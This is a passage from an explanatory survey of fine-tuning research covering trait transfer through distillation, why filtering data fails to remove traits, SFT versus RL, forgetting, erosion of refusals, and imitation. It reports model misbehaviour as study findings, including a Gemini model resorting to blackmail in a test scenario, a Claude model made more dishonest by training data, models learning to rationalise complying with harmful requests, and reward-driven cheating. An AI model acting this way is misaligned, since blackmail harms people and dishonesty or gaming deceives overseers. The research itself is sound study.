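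Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their experiments it depended on the size of the LoRA, a small set of extra weights that developers often train instead of the full network, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also tended to fade if the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, changed between training and testing. But Tang and colleagues got transfer when training all the weights of a small model, so LoRA can't be the full explanation.

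With on-policy distillation on ordinary text, the starting point mattered much less. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. The text never mentioned bears, but the teacher's probabilities at each position still included one for the word "bear". When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the calculation, transfer fell sharply. A developer who filters only the text in such a setup therefore doesn't remove everything that can pass on the preference.

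### Why deleting examples may not delete a trait

Google DeepMind's interpretability team met the same difficulty in a more realistic setting. Removing undesirable answers from fine-tuning data often worked surprisingly badly, and in June 2026 Google DeepMind published a study of why. It looked at three traits that Gemini 3 Flash shows after supervised fine-tuning:

- **Negative emotion:** it expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.
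- **Date confusion:** it doubts that the year is really 2026 when summarising documents from that year.
- **Blackmail:** it resorts to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

The researchers randomly chose 10,000 prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model without these traits. The original answers came from the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote another set of answers to the same prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash separately on each set.

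The student showed date confusion and blackmail when trained on Gemini's answers, but largely lost both when trained on the original answers. The student and the prompts were the same each time, so the difference must have come from the answers. Answers from Kimi and GLM confirmed that the teacher mattered. Negative emotion, by contrast, hardly depended on which teacher answered the prompts, but fell when the team switched from Gemini's usual prompts to Olmo's.

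The team next looked for the answers responsible. An automatic rater picked out 540 prompts on which the Gemini answer or the original answer involved role-play, and 734 on which either mentioned a date. The role-play prompts turned out to control blackmail, and the date prompts controlled date confusion. Both traits behaved the same way:

| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Trait in the student |
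|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Present |
| Deleted | Gemini | Present |
| Original | Gemini | Absent |
| Original | Original | Absent |
| Deleted | Original | Absent |
| Gemini | Original | Present |

The second and third rows show why filtering fails. In the blackmail experiment, both students trained on the same 9,460 Gemini answers to prompts other than the role-play ones. Those answers were enough to produce blackmail when the role-play prompts were removed, but not when another teacher answered those prompts. Filtering removes evidence for a trait but adds none against it, whereas another teacher's answers do add it, much as the 164 conflicting examples did in the sea-trade experiment.

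Blackmail also spread more easily than date confusion. When the team mixed the two sets of answers at random, date confusion rose steadily with Gemini's share, while a smaller share was enough to spread blackmail. Blackmail also increased when the team added Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, all of which one of the teachers had refused. The researchers suggest that Gemini blackmails because it tends to role-play, so a student that learns to role-play also learns to act out the scenario.

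Subliminal learning is an unlikely cause. The researchers point out that the teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the student, Gemini 3 Flash, started from different weights. This argument is weaker now that Tang and colleagues have found that a shared start is not strictly necessary. But the swaps are also evidence against subliminal learning. A hidden signal should run through all of the teacher's answers, whatever their subject, so replacing 5% of them should make little difference, but the effect depended heavily on which 5% the team replaced.

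### Comparing the explanations

Three explanations remain for why a trait survives filtering. First, the filter may miss mild examples. It may remove an answer that openly doubts the date but keep one that is merely hesitant about recent events, and the student may generalise from hesitancy to open doubt. Second, the model may infer a whole character, as in the persona selection model, and the remaining answers may still suggest that character. Third, the data may not cover the test situation, so the model falls back on its pretraining prior.

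They make different predictions for the two kinds of deletion:

| Explanation | Deleting prompts from Gemini's answers | Deleting prompts from the original answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mild examples slip through | Trait persists if enough mild examples remain | Trait stays absent |
| The model infers a character | Trait persists if the other answers suggest the same character | Trait stays absent |
| Pretraining fills the gap | Trait persists | Trait returns |

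The trait did not return in the last case, so a gap filled from pretraining can't be the main cause of date confusion or blackmail in these experiments, although the original answers to other prompts may have covered part of the gap. Pretraining seems to matter more for negative emotion. When the team fine-tuned the pretrained Olmo and Gemini models on the same data, Olmo expressed much less negative emotion than Gemini.

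Pretraining also has some influence on emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) took models' internal representations of test prompts before harmful fine-tuning and used them to predict how harmful the models' answers would be afterwards. These predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in harmfulness. The rest presumably depends on the fine-tuning data and on chance.

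It is harder to tell whether the model generalised from mild examples or inferred a character. The link from role-play to blackmail looks like ordinary generalisation from related examples, as does the weaker effect on prompts far from the training data. But mild examples can't easily explain the class control, where the same insecure code had a different effect because the user had asked for it. The persona selection model would predict that difference.

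The evidence also counts against a simple version of the persona account. If the student had learned one general "Gemini character", the three Gemini traits should have appeared and disappeared together, but they didn't. Similarly, Domingues and colleagues scored eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ widely in which kinds they showed. The persona selection model can accommodate these results because it allows for a mixture of characters that varies with the prompt, but that flexibility also makes it hard to refute. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the resulting character will be.

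Different explanations may hold for different traits. Domingues and colleagues add that researchers have supported the rival accounts of emergent misalignment with different models, datasets and training methods, so the existing results can't settle the dispute.

### What a reader of the data can miss

Developers often check a dataset by reading it, which works for spotting plainly wrong examples but less well for predicting the effects of the set as a whole. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested how well machine-learning researchers could predict such effects. The researchers read samples from 64 datasets and tried to identify a behaviour that training on each one would produce. They were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model was right in 86%.

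Ye and colleagues looked specifically for datasets with surprising effects, so people would probably do better on typical data. But such effects also occur by accident. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. After the model's release, the dataset turned out to have made it more dishonest.

A seemingly harmless sentence in the training data can change a model's behaviour in ways a reader would not expect. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) fine-tuned a small model on maths solutions with the final answer in a box. On questions outside maths, such as requests for gift advice, the model boxed its answers 10.3% of the time. When they added one sentence to the training answers, stating that the question was from a larger set of problems, the rate rose to 62.5%. They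 have no explanation for the increase.

Training a trial model and testing it can reveal effects that people miss when reading the data, provided the tests include cues from that data, such as its formats and topics. If an unwanted trait appears, the DeepMind results suggest keeping the relevant prompts and replacing their answers with those of a teacher that lacks the trait. Finding those prompts is difficult. The DeepMind team guessed that role-play would matter for blackmail, and it still doesn't know which of the other 9,460 answers preserved the trait after the deletion.

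## Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

Many of the problems with learning from examples arise because someone else wrote the text the model trains on. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model trains on its own answers instead, guided by a numerical reward. In GRPO, a widely used version of RL, the model answers each prompt several times. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards for that prompt more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

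RL could have an advantage over supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because it trains on the model's own outputs, because it can make bad outputs less likely, or because it rewards any answer that gets the right result, while SFT rewards only the demonstrated wording. *InfoSFT* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) makes this last difference precise by rewriting SFT as a form of RL in which the model samples answers and the reward is zero unless an answer matches the demonstration exactly. The reward for an exact match is one divided by the probability the model gave that answer.

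In the example about Australia's capital, the model gave "It is Canberra" a probability of 0.1. SFT therefore acts like RL with a reward of 10 for that answer and 0 for "The capital is Canberra". A reward for correctness would be 1 for both. If the model would produce a demonstrated answer only once in a million attempts, RL would almost never sample it, but SFT gives it full weight.

### Memorising and generalising

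In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on tasks whose rules they could change. In a card game, the model had to use arithmetic to make 24 from four cards. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model followed directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and was tested with relative ones such as "slightly left". The prompt stated the current rule each time.

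The researchers also changed the model's visual inputs, from black suits to red ones and from New York to other cities. They gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B initial SFT, then continued training with either RL or more SFT, using the same amount of compute for each.

| Test | Before, % | After RL, % | After more SFT, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
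| Navigation from text, new directions | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation from images, new directions | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards as images, red suits | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation from images, other cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

The scores for new directions count correct steps, and the others count completed tasks. In every test, further SFT made the model worse than it was at the start. Before the further training on compass directions, the model chose the right step 80.8% of the time with relative directions on the text version of the navigation task. So part of what the title calls memorising is the loss of an ability the model already had.

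Underspecification alone can't explain the difference. A model that always counts a king as 10 also earns full reward in RL training, so neither the reward nor the demonstrations required the model to read the rule in the prompt. RL seems to have preserved more of the model's habit of reading that rule.

RL's success also depended on repeated checking and on the initial SFT. A program checked the model's answer, and the model could then revise it. RL's gain on the new card values was 6 percentage points with ten checks but only half a point with one. Without the initial SFT, RL failed completely, because the untuned model wrote long, rambling responses from which no reward could be calculated. If the initial SFT had gone too far, RL could not restore performance under the new rules.

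### A reply about long reasoning

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that some reported failures of SFT come from stopping too early, using poor data or starting with a weak model. They fine-tuned pretrained models on about 20,000 maths problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, had written the answers, including its long reasoning, and the researchers kept only the correct ones.

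After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B was much better at maths, only slightly better at some other subjects, and worse at following instructions. This matched the earlier reports. When training continued for eight passes, many of the scores that had dropped rose above their starting level. The model's answers grew very long during the dip and then became shorter. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model copies the length of the reasoning first and learns to use its methods later.

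They also trained the same model on other data for the same number of passes:

| Training data | Competition maths, % | Coding, % | Science, % | Following instructions, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Maths with long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Same answers, reasoning removed | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
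| Long reasoning about Countdown | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

The Countdown number game contains almost no mathematical knowledge, so the improvement in science probably came from habits such as checking a result and going back after a dead end. The human solutions, which often skipped steps, made the model worse at nearly everything.

Repeating examples helped more than using more of them. With the same number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on competition maths, against 48.0% for a single pass through 20,000. Stronger models also gained more. The 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse on every test and kept writing overlong answers.

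Ren and colleagues also trained the 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the same problems, for the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and the results on general abilities were mixed. Ren and colleagues don't conclude that SFT is better, since the two methods used different amounts of computing. The model also learned from a stronger model's solutions under SFT, but only from its own attempts under GRPO.

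The slogan "SFT memorises, RL generalises" is therefore wrong as a general claim. But Ren and colleagues did not repeat the tests in which a rule changes, and Chu and colleagues had trained their models without long reasoning. The result from Chu and colleagues is still a reason for caution about narrow fine-tuning on short answers.

An earlier dispute also concerned the quality of the demonstrations. Some developers fine-tuned a model on answers from one AI model, then trained it further on feedback from another, and credited the second stage with large gains. In 2024, Archit Sharma and others pointed out that the model writing the demonstrations, often GPT-3.5, was usually weaker than the one giving feedback, often GPT-4. When GPT-4 also wrote the demonstrations, fine-tuning alone could match or beat the two-stage method, so much of the apparent benefit of feedback had come from using a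 weaker model for the demonstrations.

### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, studied how models lose old abilities when trained on new tasks. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of versions with different settings, to compare SFT and RL at the same level of success. The RL versions improved at the new task with almost no change on unrelated tests. The SFT versions made similar improvements but scored substantially lower on the unrelated tests.

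The researchers then looked for a quantity that would predict the losses under either method. The best one was

KL(starting model‖fine-tuned model), averaged over prompts from the new task

This is surprising because the calculation uses no prompts from the old tasks. In a small image experiment, a curve based on this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the network's weights or internal activity had moved explained at most 58%. In the language models, the curve explained 71%.

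In the image experiment, a small network had to indicate whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the right kind, so an image of a 4 could correctly be labelled 2 or 8. The researchers worked out which correct labels would change the network least and used them for SFT. The network then forgot even less than it did with RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network also matched RL's results. Forgetting therefore depended on the behaviour the network was trained towards rather than on the training method.

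RL tends to aim for something close to the starting model because it begins with answers the model already gives. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability Z. Let p be its original distribution over answers, and let p⁺ contain only the right answers, in their original proportions. For any distribution q that is always right,

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p⁺) + log(1/Z)

The last term is the same for every such q, and the first is zero only when q equals p⁺. So the smallest change that gives perfect accuracy is to remove the wrong answers and keep the right ones in the same proportions to each other. Training a model on its own correct answers makes this change.

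With invented probabilities for the question about Australia's capital, the two methods compare as follows:

| | Starting model | Own right answers kept | Demonstrator's wording only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is Canberra" | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Right answer in other words | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| KL from starting model | 0 | 0.92 | 2.30 |

Both fine-tuned models are always right, but the one that copies the demonstrator has moved much further.

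Shenfeld and colleagues prove that a standard form of RL ends at the successful policy closest to the starting model, under conditions that a real neural network may not meet. The proof uses the KL divergence with the fine-tuned model first, while the best predictor of forgetting is the KL divergence with the starting model first. This difference may not matter much, since the version used in the proof still explained 93% of the variation in forgetting in the image experiment.

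To find out whether penalising wrong answers also played a part, they compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

| Method | Trains on the model's own answers | Penalises wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Little |
| 1–0 Reinforce | Yes | No | Little |
| SFT | No | No | More |
| SimPO | No | Yes | More |

1–0 Reinforce amounts to sampling answers from the model and fine-tuning it on the correct ones. Models trained this way forget little, which suggests that imitation itself does little damage when the model generates the training text.

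### Where the account needs qualifying

The link between KL divergence and forgetting is weaker in other experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports that RL changes models less than supervised fine-tuning does and makes them forget less, but the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets was only 0.52.

How much a model changes on a new task is only an indirect measure of how much it forgets of an old one. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) points out that when a model has already learned an old task as well as it can, the rise in its log loss on that task equals KL(old model‖new model) on the old task's prompts. A change on the new task therefore predicts forgetting only if the model's predictions on the old task change too. A large enough model should in principle be able to learn new material without changing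 its other predictions. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing text the model wrote before fine-tuning into the training data greatly reduces forgetting, and that model size, the amount of data and the learning rates also affect how much the model forgets.

RL can also cause forgetting. *CFA* (2026) describes severe losses after RL in models that process images, although text-only models in the same study lost less than one percentage point on average. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found losses even on the prompts used for training. On maths problems, the model kept learning to solve new ones while getting worse at others, and the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was correct fell.

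Results also depend on how well the demonstrations suit the learner. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), demonstrations from Qwen3-32B caused far broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a Qwen model. The fine-tuned Qwen model even beat the RL-trained models on a hard science test outside its training.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows how correct demonstrations could damage an ability. In its simplified model, every question has one of two answers, and each answer can be worded in several ways. The teacher is always right but prefers certain wordings. SFT trains the model to copy these preferences, while RL rewards every wording of the right answer equally.

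Suppose a teacher always expresses "yes" in the same way but divides "no" between two wordings. On an old question, the fine-tuned model might give "yes" a probability of 0.45 and each wording of "no" 0.275. If the model always writes the most likely wording, it now writes "yes", even though "no" has a higher total probability of 0.55. Liang and colleagues prove that SFT can cause errors on a previously mastered task in this way, while RL causes none. The proof assumes a very simple network, a starting model with no preferences of its own and a teacher that prefers one of the answers more strongly.

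In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) compared 19 SFT models with the models they came from and found that scores for general abilities had dropped by 33 percentage points on average. Models fine-tuned to estimate the nutritional value of meals described in English usually replied in the wrong language when prompted in languages other than English, and one estimated the carbohydrate content of "Hello, world!".

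Their remedy is to run both models. The fine-tuned model answers first, then the original model reads that answer and writes the final one. This kept 92% of the gains from fine-tuning and recovered 94% of the losses, but it requires generating two answers. It shows that the original model's abilities are still useful, though it doesn't restore the ones the fine-tuned model lost.

Developers can also change the loss. Sabbaghi and colleagues give each demonstrated token a weight that depends on the probability q the model gives it:

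weight = q · (log(0.93/0.07) − log(q/(1 − q))), or zero if this is negative

A token with a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of about 1.3, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets 0.07. Tokens with a probability above 0.93 get no weight, because the model has already learned them. On the chemistry questions, this weighting balanced new and old abilities better than ordinary SFT did. But a very unlikely token may be what the demonstration was meant to teach. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a teacher model to suggest alternatives at such points, instead of just reducing the weight.

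### Letting a model teach itself from a demonstration

A model's own answers are useful for training only if something can judge them, and developers often have demonstrations but no reward. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model as both student and teacher. The student sees only the question, while the teacher also sees a demonstration and is told to answer in its own way. The method is otherwise on-policy distillation, with the demonstration taking the place of a stronger model.

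On a tool-use task, the model chose the right tool call 42% of the time without demonstrations and every time with them. Each demonstration contained the right call, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The more relevant result is that the teacher, which is the model given demonstrations, stayed closer to the starting model's behaviour than a model fine-tuned on the same demonstrations did. Its KL divergence from the starting model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for the fine-tuned model.

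Models trained with self-distillation learned the new tasks better than those trained with SFT and lost much less of their general ability. When one model learned three tasks in turn with self-distillation, it stayed good at the earlier ones, whereas with SFT it got worse at them with each new task. Self-distillation also worked for teaching facts. After training on natural disasters from 2025, the model correctly answered 98% of questions that depended on the new facts only indirectly, compared with 80% after SFT.

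The difference was greatest for a model that reasons at length before answering. The medical training data contained answers without such reasoning. SFT on this data shortened the model's responses and reduced its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, while self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7%.

Self-distillation takes about four times as long as SFT, and the model must be good at learning from examples in its prompt. A 3-billion-parameter model did worse with self-distillation than with SFT, but a 14-billion-parameter model did seven points better. The student also sometimes opened its answers with phrases such as "Based on the text", although it had been given no text. Step-by-step reasoning was hard to teach with this method if the model didn't already reason that way, as one would expect, since the method keeps the model close to its starting point.

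Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, warn against relying on self-distillation to prevent forgetting. They tested a related version, SDPO, in which the teacher may see a correct solution or feedback on the student's attempt. They trained a model on maths, science, tool use and coding, in that order. Its score on competition maths rose from 33% to 56% after the first stage but was back at 34% by the end. Its tool-use score fell from 49% before training to 10% at the end. When the teacher was updated quickly from the student, the model collapsed after the third stage. A model trained with GRPO improved less at maths at first but finished above its starting level in every category.

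Both methods trained on the model's own text, so doing that is not enough to prevent forgetting. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to which answers the teacher makes more likely. Given the demonstration "It is Canberra", a teacher might assign that wording a probability of 0.7 and the other right wordings a total of 0.3. Its KL divergence from the starting model would be about 1.36, between the 0.92 needed to be always right and the 2.30 from copying the demonstration exactly.

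The same ordering may reconcile the two studies. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues compared self-distillation with SFT, while Wang and colleagues compared it with GRPO. Self-distillation could cause less forgetting than SFT but more than GRPO, although differences between the two versions of self-distillation may also have contributed to the different results.

### How long safety training lasts

Later training can damage a model's abilities, including its ability to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the examples are harmless and the developer has no bad intentions.

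In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and others proposed that fine-tuning can undo safety training because safety training mostly changes how a model begins its answers. They compared safety-trained models with their pretrained versions, token by token, on harmful answers. The two versions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. A pretrained model also became much safer when its answer began with a few words of refusal, because it tended to continue in the same way. If fine-tuning changes those first tokens, little in the rest of the answer brings the model back to refusing.

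Ordinary safety examples show refusals from the first word, so they don't teach a model to stop after a bad beginning, just as a driver who never leaves the middle of the road doesn't show how to steer back to it. Qi and others added examples of answers that start badly and then turn into refusals, which made the models more robust. They also reduced the damage from later fine-tuning by limiting how much it could change the model's predictions for the first few tokens.

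The two OLMo 3 versions compared in 2026 were trained on safety examples, but they still often continued a harmful answer when an attack supplied its opening.

A model that reasons before answering can also start to refuse and then comply. Ren and colleagues found that training on their maths examples made all three models they tested more likely to comply with harmful requests. The increase was much smaller when they removed the long reasoning from the same examples. After training with the reasoning, a model would often begin with a warning and then justify helping, for instance by concluding that the request was educational. Such justifications appeared in 67% of responses, compared with 31% after training without the reasoning and 6% before training. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for a way round obstacles and treated its own refusal as one of them.

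These were pretrained models without full safety training, so the figures don't show how much a finished chatbot would lose. RL may do less damage here too. In *CFA*, a small Qwen model refused 98.3% of harmful prompts both before and after RL on school maths problems. But this was one model on an easy task, so the result is only weak evidence about long RL training of agents rewarded for getting round obstacles.

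### Which stage sets a model's conduct

Most chatbots go through SFT and then RL, so their conduct could come from either stage or both. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* addressed this question for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers applied only the usual SFT to the pretrained version of each model, then compared the result with the released version, which had also gone through the later stages.

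The tests covered ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a programming task where the model could cheat on a timing test. The researchers also ran the SFT-only and released versions on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users and used a model to look for unwanted behaviour. The two versions behaved very similarly throughout. Google DeepMind had not expected this and concludes that SFT is a good place to intervene.

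The researchers caution that the finding may not apply to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini. Many of the problems flagged in the user prompts were probably false alarms. One reader suggested that the company's safety RL might be ineffective, in which case the result shows little about what RL can do. The reader also thought the tests might miss the properties that RL affects. Another reader asked how the pretrained models behaved before SFT, since without that comparison nobody can tell how much of the behaviour came from SFT and how much from pretraining.

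RL-trained models may also have written some of the SFT answers, in which case SFT could be passing on conduct that RL had shaped earlier. In *RL's Razor*, SFT on an RL-trained model's outputs reproduced RL's results. The DeepMind team's filtering experiments showed that the choice of teacher can strongly affect a student's traits.

RL can change a model's conduct when the reward favours the change. In a 2025 OpenAI study of persona features, researchers rewarded a reasoning model for giving wrong answers on narrow subjects, and the model became misaligned more broadly. The Gemini result is easier to understand if most of the later RL rewarded success at tasks such as maths and coding. *RL's Razor* would then predict little change in how the models treat users, because the policy closest to the original model that solves the tasks need not behave differently elsewhere. If a model can earn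 the reward by cheating, however, the reward favours a change in its behaviour.

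## Whether an imitator can do better than its demonstrators

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for answers better than any demonstrator's, but imitation rewards it only for matching the demonstrators more closely. It seems to follow that an imitator can't do better than its demonstrators. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, say roughly this about models that copy a commercial chatbot.

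Whether an imitator can do better than its demonstrators depends on what "better" means. It might be more reliable, making the same kinds of decision with fewer slips. It might be more skilled, because it brings abilities of its own to the task. Or it might do something that no demonstrator can do.

### Cancelling out mistakes

Suppose three people answer a set of yes-or-no questions, and each gets 30% of them wrong, at random and independently. A model trained on their answers learns what share of them said yes to each question. If it samples its answers in those proportions, it will also be wrong 30% of the time. If it always gives the more common answer, it is wrong only when at least two of the three were wrong:

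3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

That is 21.6% of questions. The gain from adding more people depends on whether they make the same mistakes:

| Demonstrators | Independent mistakes | A third of mistakes shared | All mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 21.4% | 30% |
| 11 | 7.8% | 11.8% | 30% |
| Very many | 0% | 10% | 30% |

In the third column, everyone gets the same 10% of the questions wrong and makes independent mistakes on the rest. The shared mistakes make little difference with three people, but adding more people can never bring the error below 10%.

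Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a model can earn a higher reward than its best demonstrator. In their basic setting, each demonstrator is equally likely to have supplied any given example. A model that fits the data perfectly and samples from the distribution it has learned then earns the average of the demonstrators' rewards, which can't exceed the best one. Lowering the temperature can let the model beat the best demonstrator. Near zero, the model almost always picks its most likely action, which amounts to a majority vote among the demonstrators.

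The vote can also combine different specialities. Suppose five doctors each know one field and guess at random among ten diagnoses in the other four. If cases are spread evenly over the fields, each doctor is right 28% of the time. In any one case, the right diagnosis gets 28% of the doctors' combined probability and each wrong one gets 8%, so a model that picks the most likely diagnosis is always right.

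Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained small transformers to predict moves in games from Lichess, an online chess site, using only games between players rated below a chosen limit. The models received the moves as text and were not given the board or the rules. At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a model rated 450 points above the best player in its training data would score about 93% against that player.

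Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. One would expect this if weak players often play reasonably and then blunder badly, since different players blunder in different ways.

A third model, trained only on players rated up to 1500, did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who does. Players in the 1500 dataset did vary their moves less in common positions than players in the other two datasets. This supports the explanation only modestly, because there were just three datasets and few common positions outside the openings. They add that removing errors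 gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. In long tasks, demonstrators' mistakes also affect which situations the recordings contain, which is the difficulty the noisy-teacher theorem describes.

A model can sharpen its own behaviour in a similar way. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) trains a model towards a version of itself in which the probability of each whole answer is raised to a power and rescaled, so that likely answers become even more likely. With a fourth power, for example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. The training doubled Qwen3-8B-Base's single-attempt score on AIME, a maths competition, from 7.1% to 14.2%, although the training questions were school word problems and there was no stronger teacher.

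The share of problems the model solved within four attempts also rose, from 16.7% to 26.7%. *Sharpen Without Search* cites a larger gain in another model to argue that selecting among answers the original model already gives could not produce such an effect. But four attempts are too few to show what a model can produce. A model might give the right answer only once in 50 attempts, yet more often than any single wrong answer. Sharpening would then make the right answer frequent, and the model more reliable, without giving it a new skill.

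### Where a fine-tuned model's skill comes from

A language model doesn't get all its abilities from the people who write its fine-tuning examples. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which formats to use with people.

If this hypothesis is right, the demonstrators' skill doesn't limit the model's. Someone who knows no chemistry can show a model what a helpful answer looks like, and the model can give helpful answers about chemistry. But the hypothesis also implies that copying a more skilled demonstrator won't make a model much more skilled.

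Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 examples, most of them from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. Human raters then compared its answers to 300 prompts with those of other chatbots. They judged its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and at least as good as that of Google's Bard in 58%. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of a model with the same pretraining but 52,000 fine-tuning examples.

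These results show that a few examples can produce answers people like, but not that the answers are correct. *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, an online essay, objects that the evidence includes no benchmark tests. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) ran such tests after fine-tuning Llama-3 8B on either the LIMA examples or 1,000 examples of a particular task. The task examples worked far better on school maths and multi-step reasoning questions.

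So models learn more from examples than how to talk to users. But the comparison doesn't show that they learned the maths itself from 1,000 solutions, because the solutions may have brought out abilities the models already had. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* supports this reading. It reports that a pretrained model can perform strongly as an assistant with examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so the abilities must come from pretraining.

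### Copying a stronger chatbot

In 2023, many developers hoped to match ChatGPT cheaply by fine-tuning open models on its answers. Gudibande and colleagues tried this, training models of up to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of text. Raters judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

The models had learned the style very well. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitator 81%. A second answer from ChatGPT itself did so 83% of the time. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the same kind of training lowered the scores:

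| Fine-tuning data | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Varied ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, which requires an exact match, because training on conversations makes a model's answers longer. But Gudibande and colleagues found no improvement in coding or problem solving either. Imitation on a narrow task worked much better, and using a larger pretrained model helped more than adding conversations. They concluded that developers would gain most from building better pretrained models.

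The raters had missed the difference because the imitators sounded confident and well organised, which people without expert knowledge or the time to check can easily mistake for competence.

### When the demonstrations include the reasoning

An ordinary chatbot answer contains a result and perhaps a short explanation. In 2025 and 2026, developers also trained smaller models on the long reasoning that stronger models write before they answer, including their checks and abandoned attempts. Training on this reasoning can teach a smaller model much more than style.

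In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on reasoning written by its R1 model. In the maths experiments by Ren and colleagues, most of the gain disappeared when the demonstrations gave the same answers without the long reasoning.

A likely reason for the difference from 2023 is that methods are more reusable than facts. A habit of checking each step can help with almost any calculation, while learning who sang a particular song doesn't help with the next factual question. The 2023 demonstrations mostly left out the steps that would have taught such habits.

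The newer results still fit part of the older conclusion. Work in 2025 showed that training on about a thousand reasoning examples can make a large model much better at competition maths. That is too few examples to teach it much mathematics from scratch, so they probably teach it to use what it learned in pretraining, and a weaker pretrained model would have less to use.

A student can also do better than its teacher's average if someone can check the teacher's answers and developers discard the wrong ones before training. With a perfect filter, even a teacher that is right 60% of the time can supply only correct demonstrations.

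### A strong student with a weak supervisor

Suppose the only available teacher is less able than the student and nobody can remove its mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this as a model for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They worked at OpenAI with pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, and their procedure had three stages:

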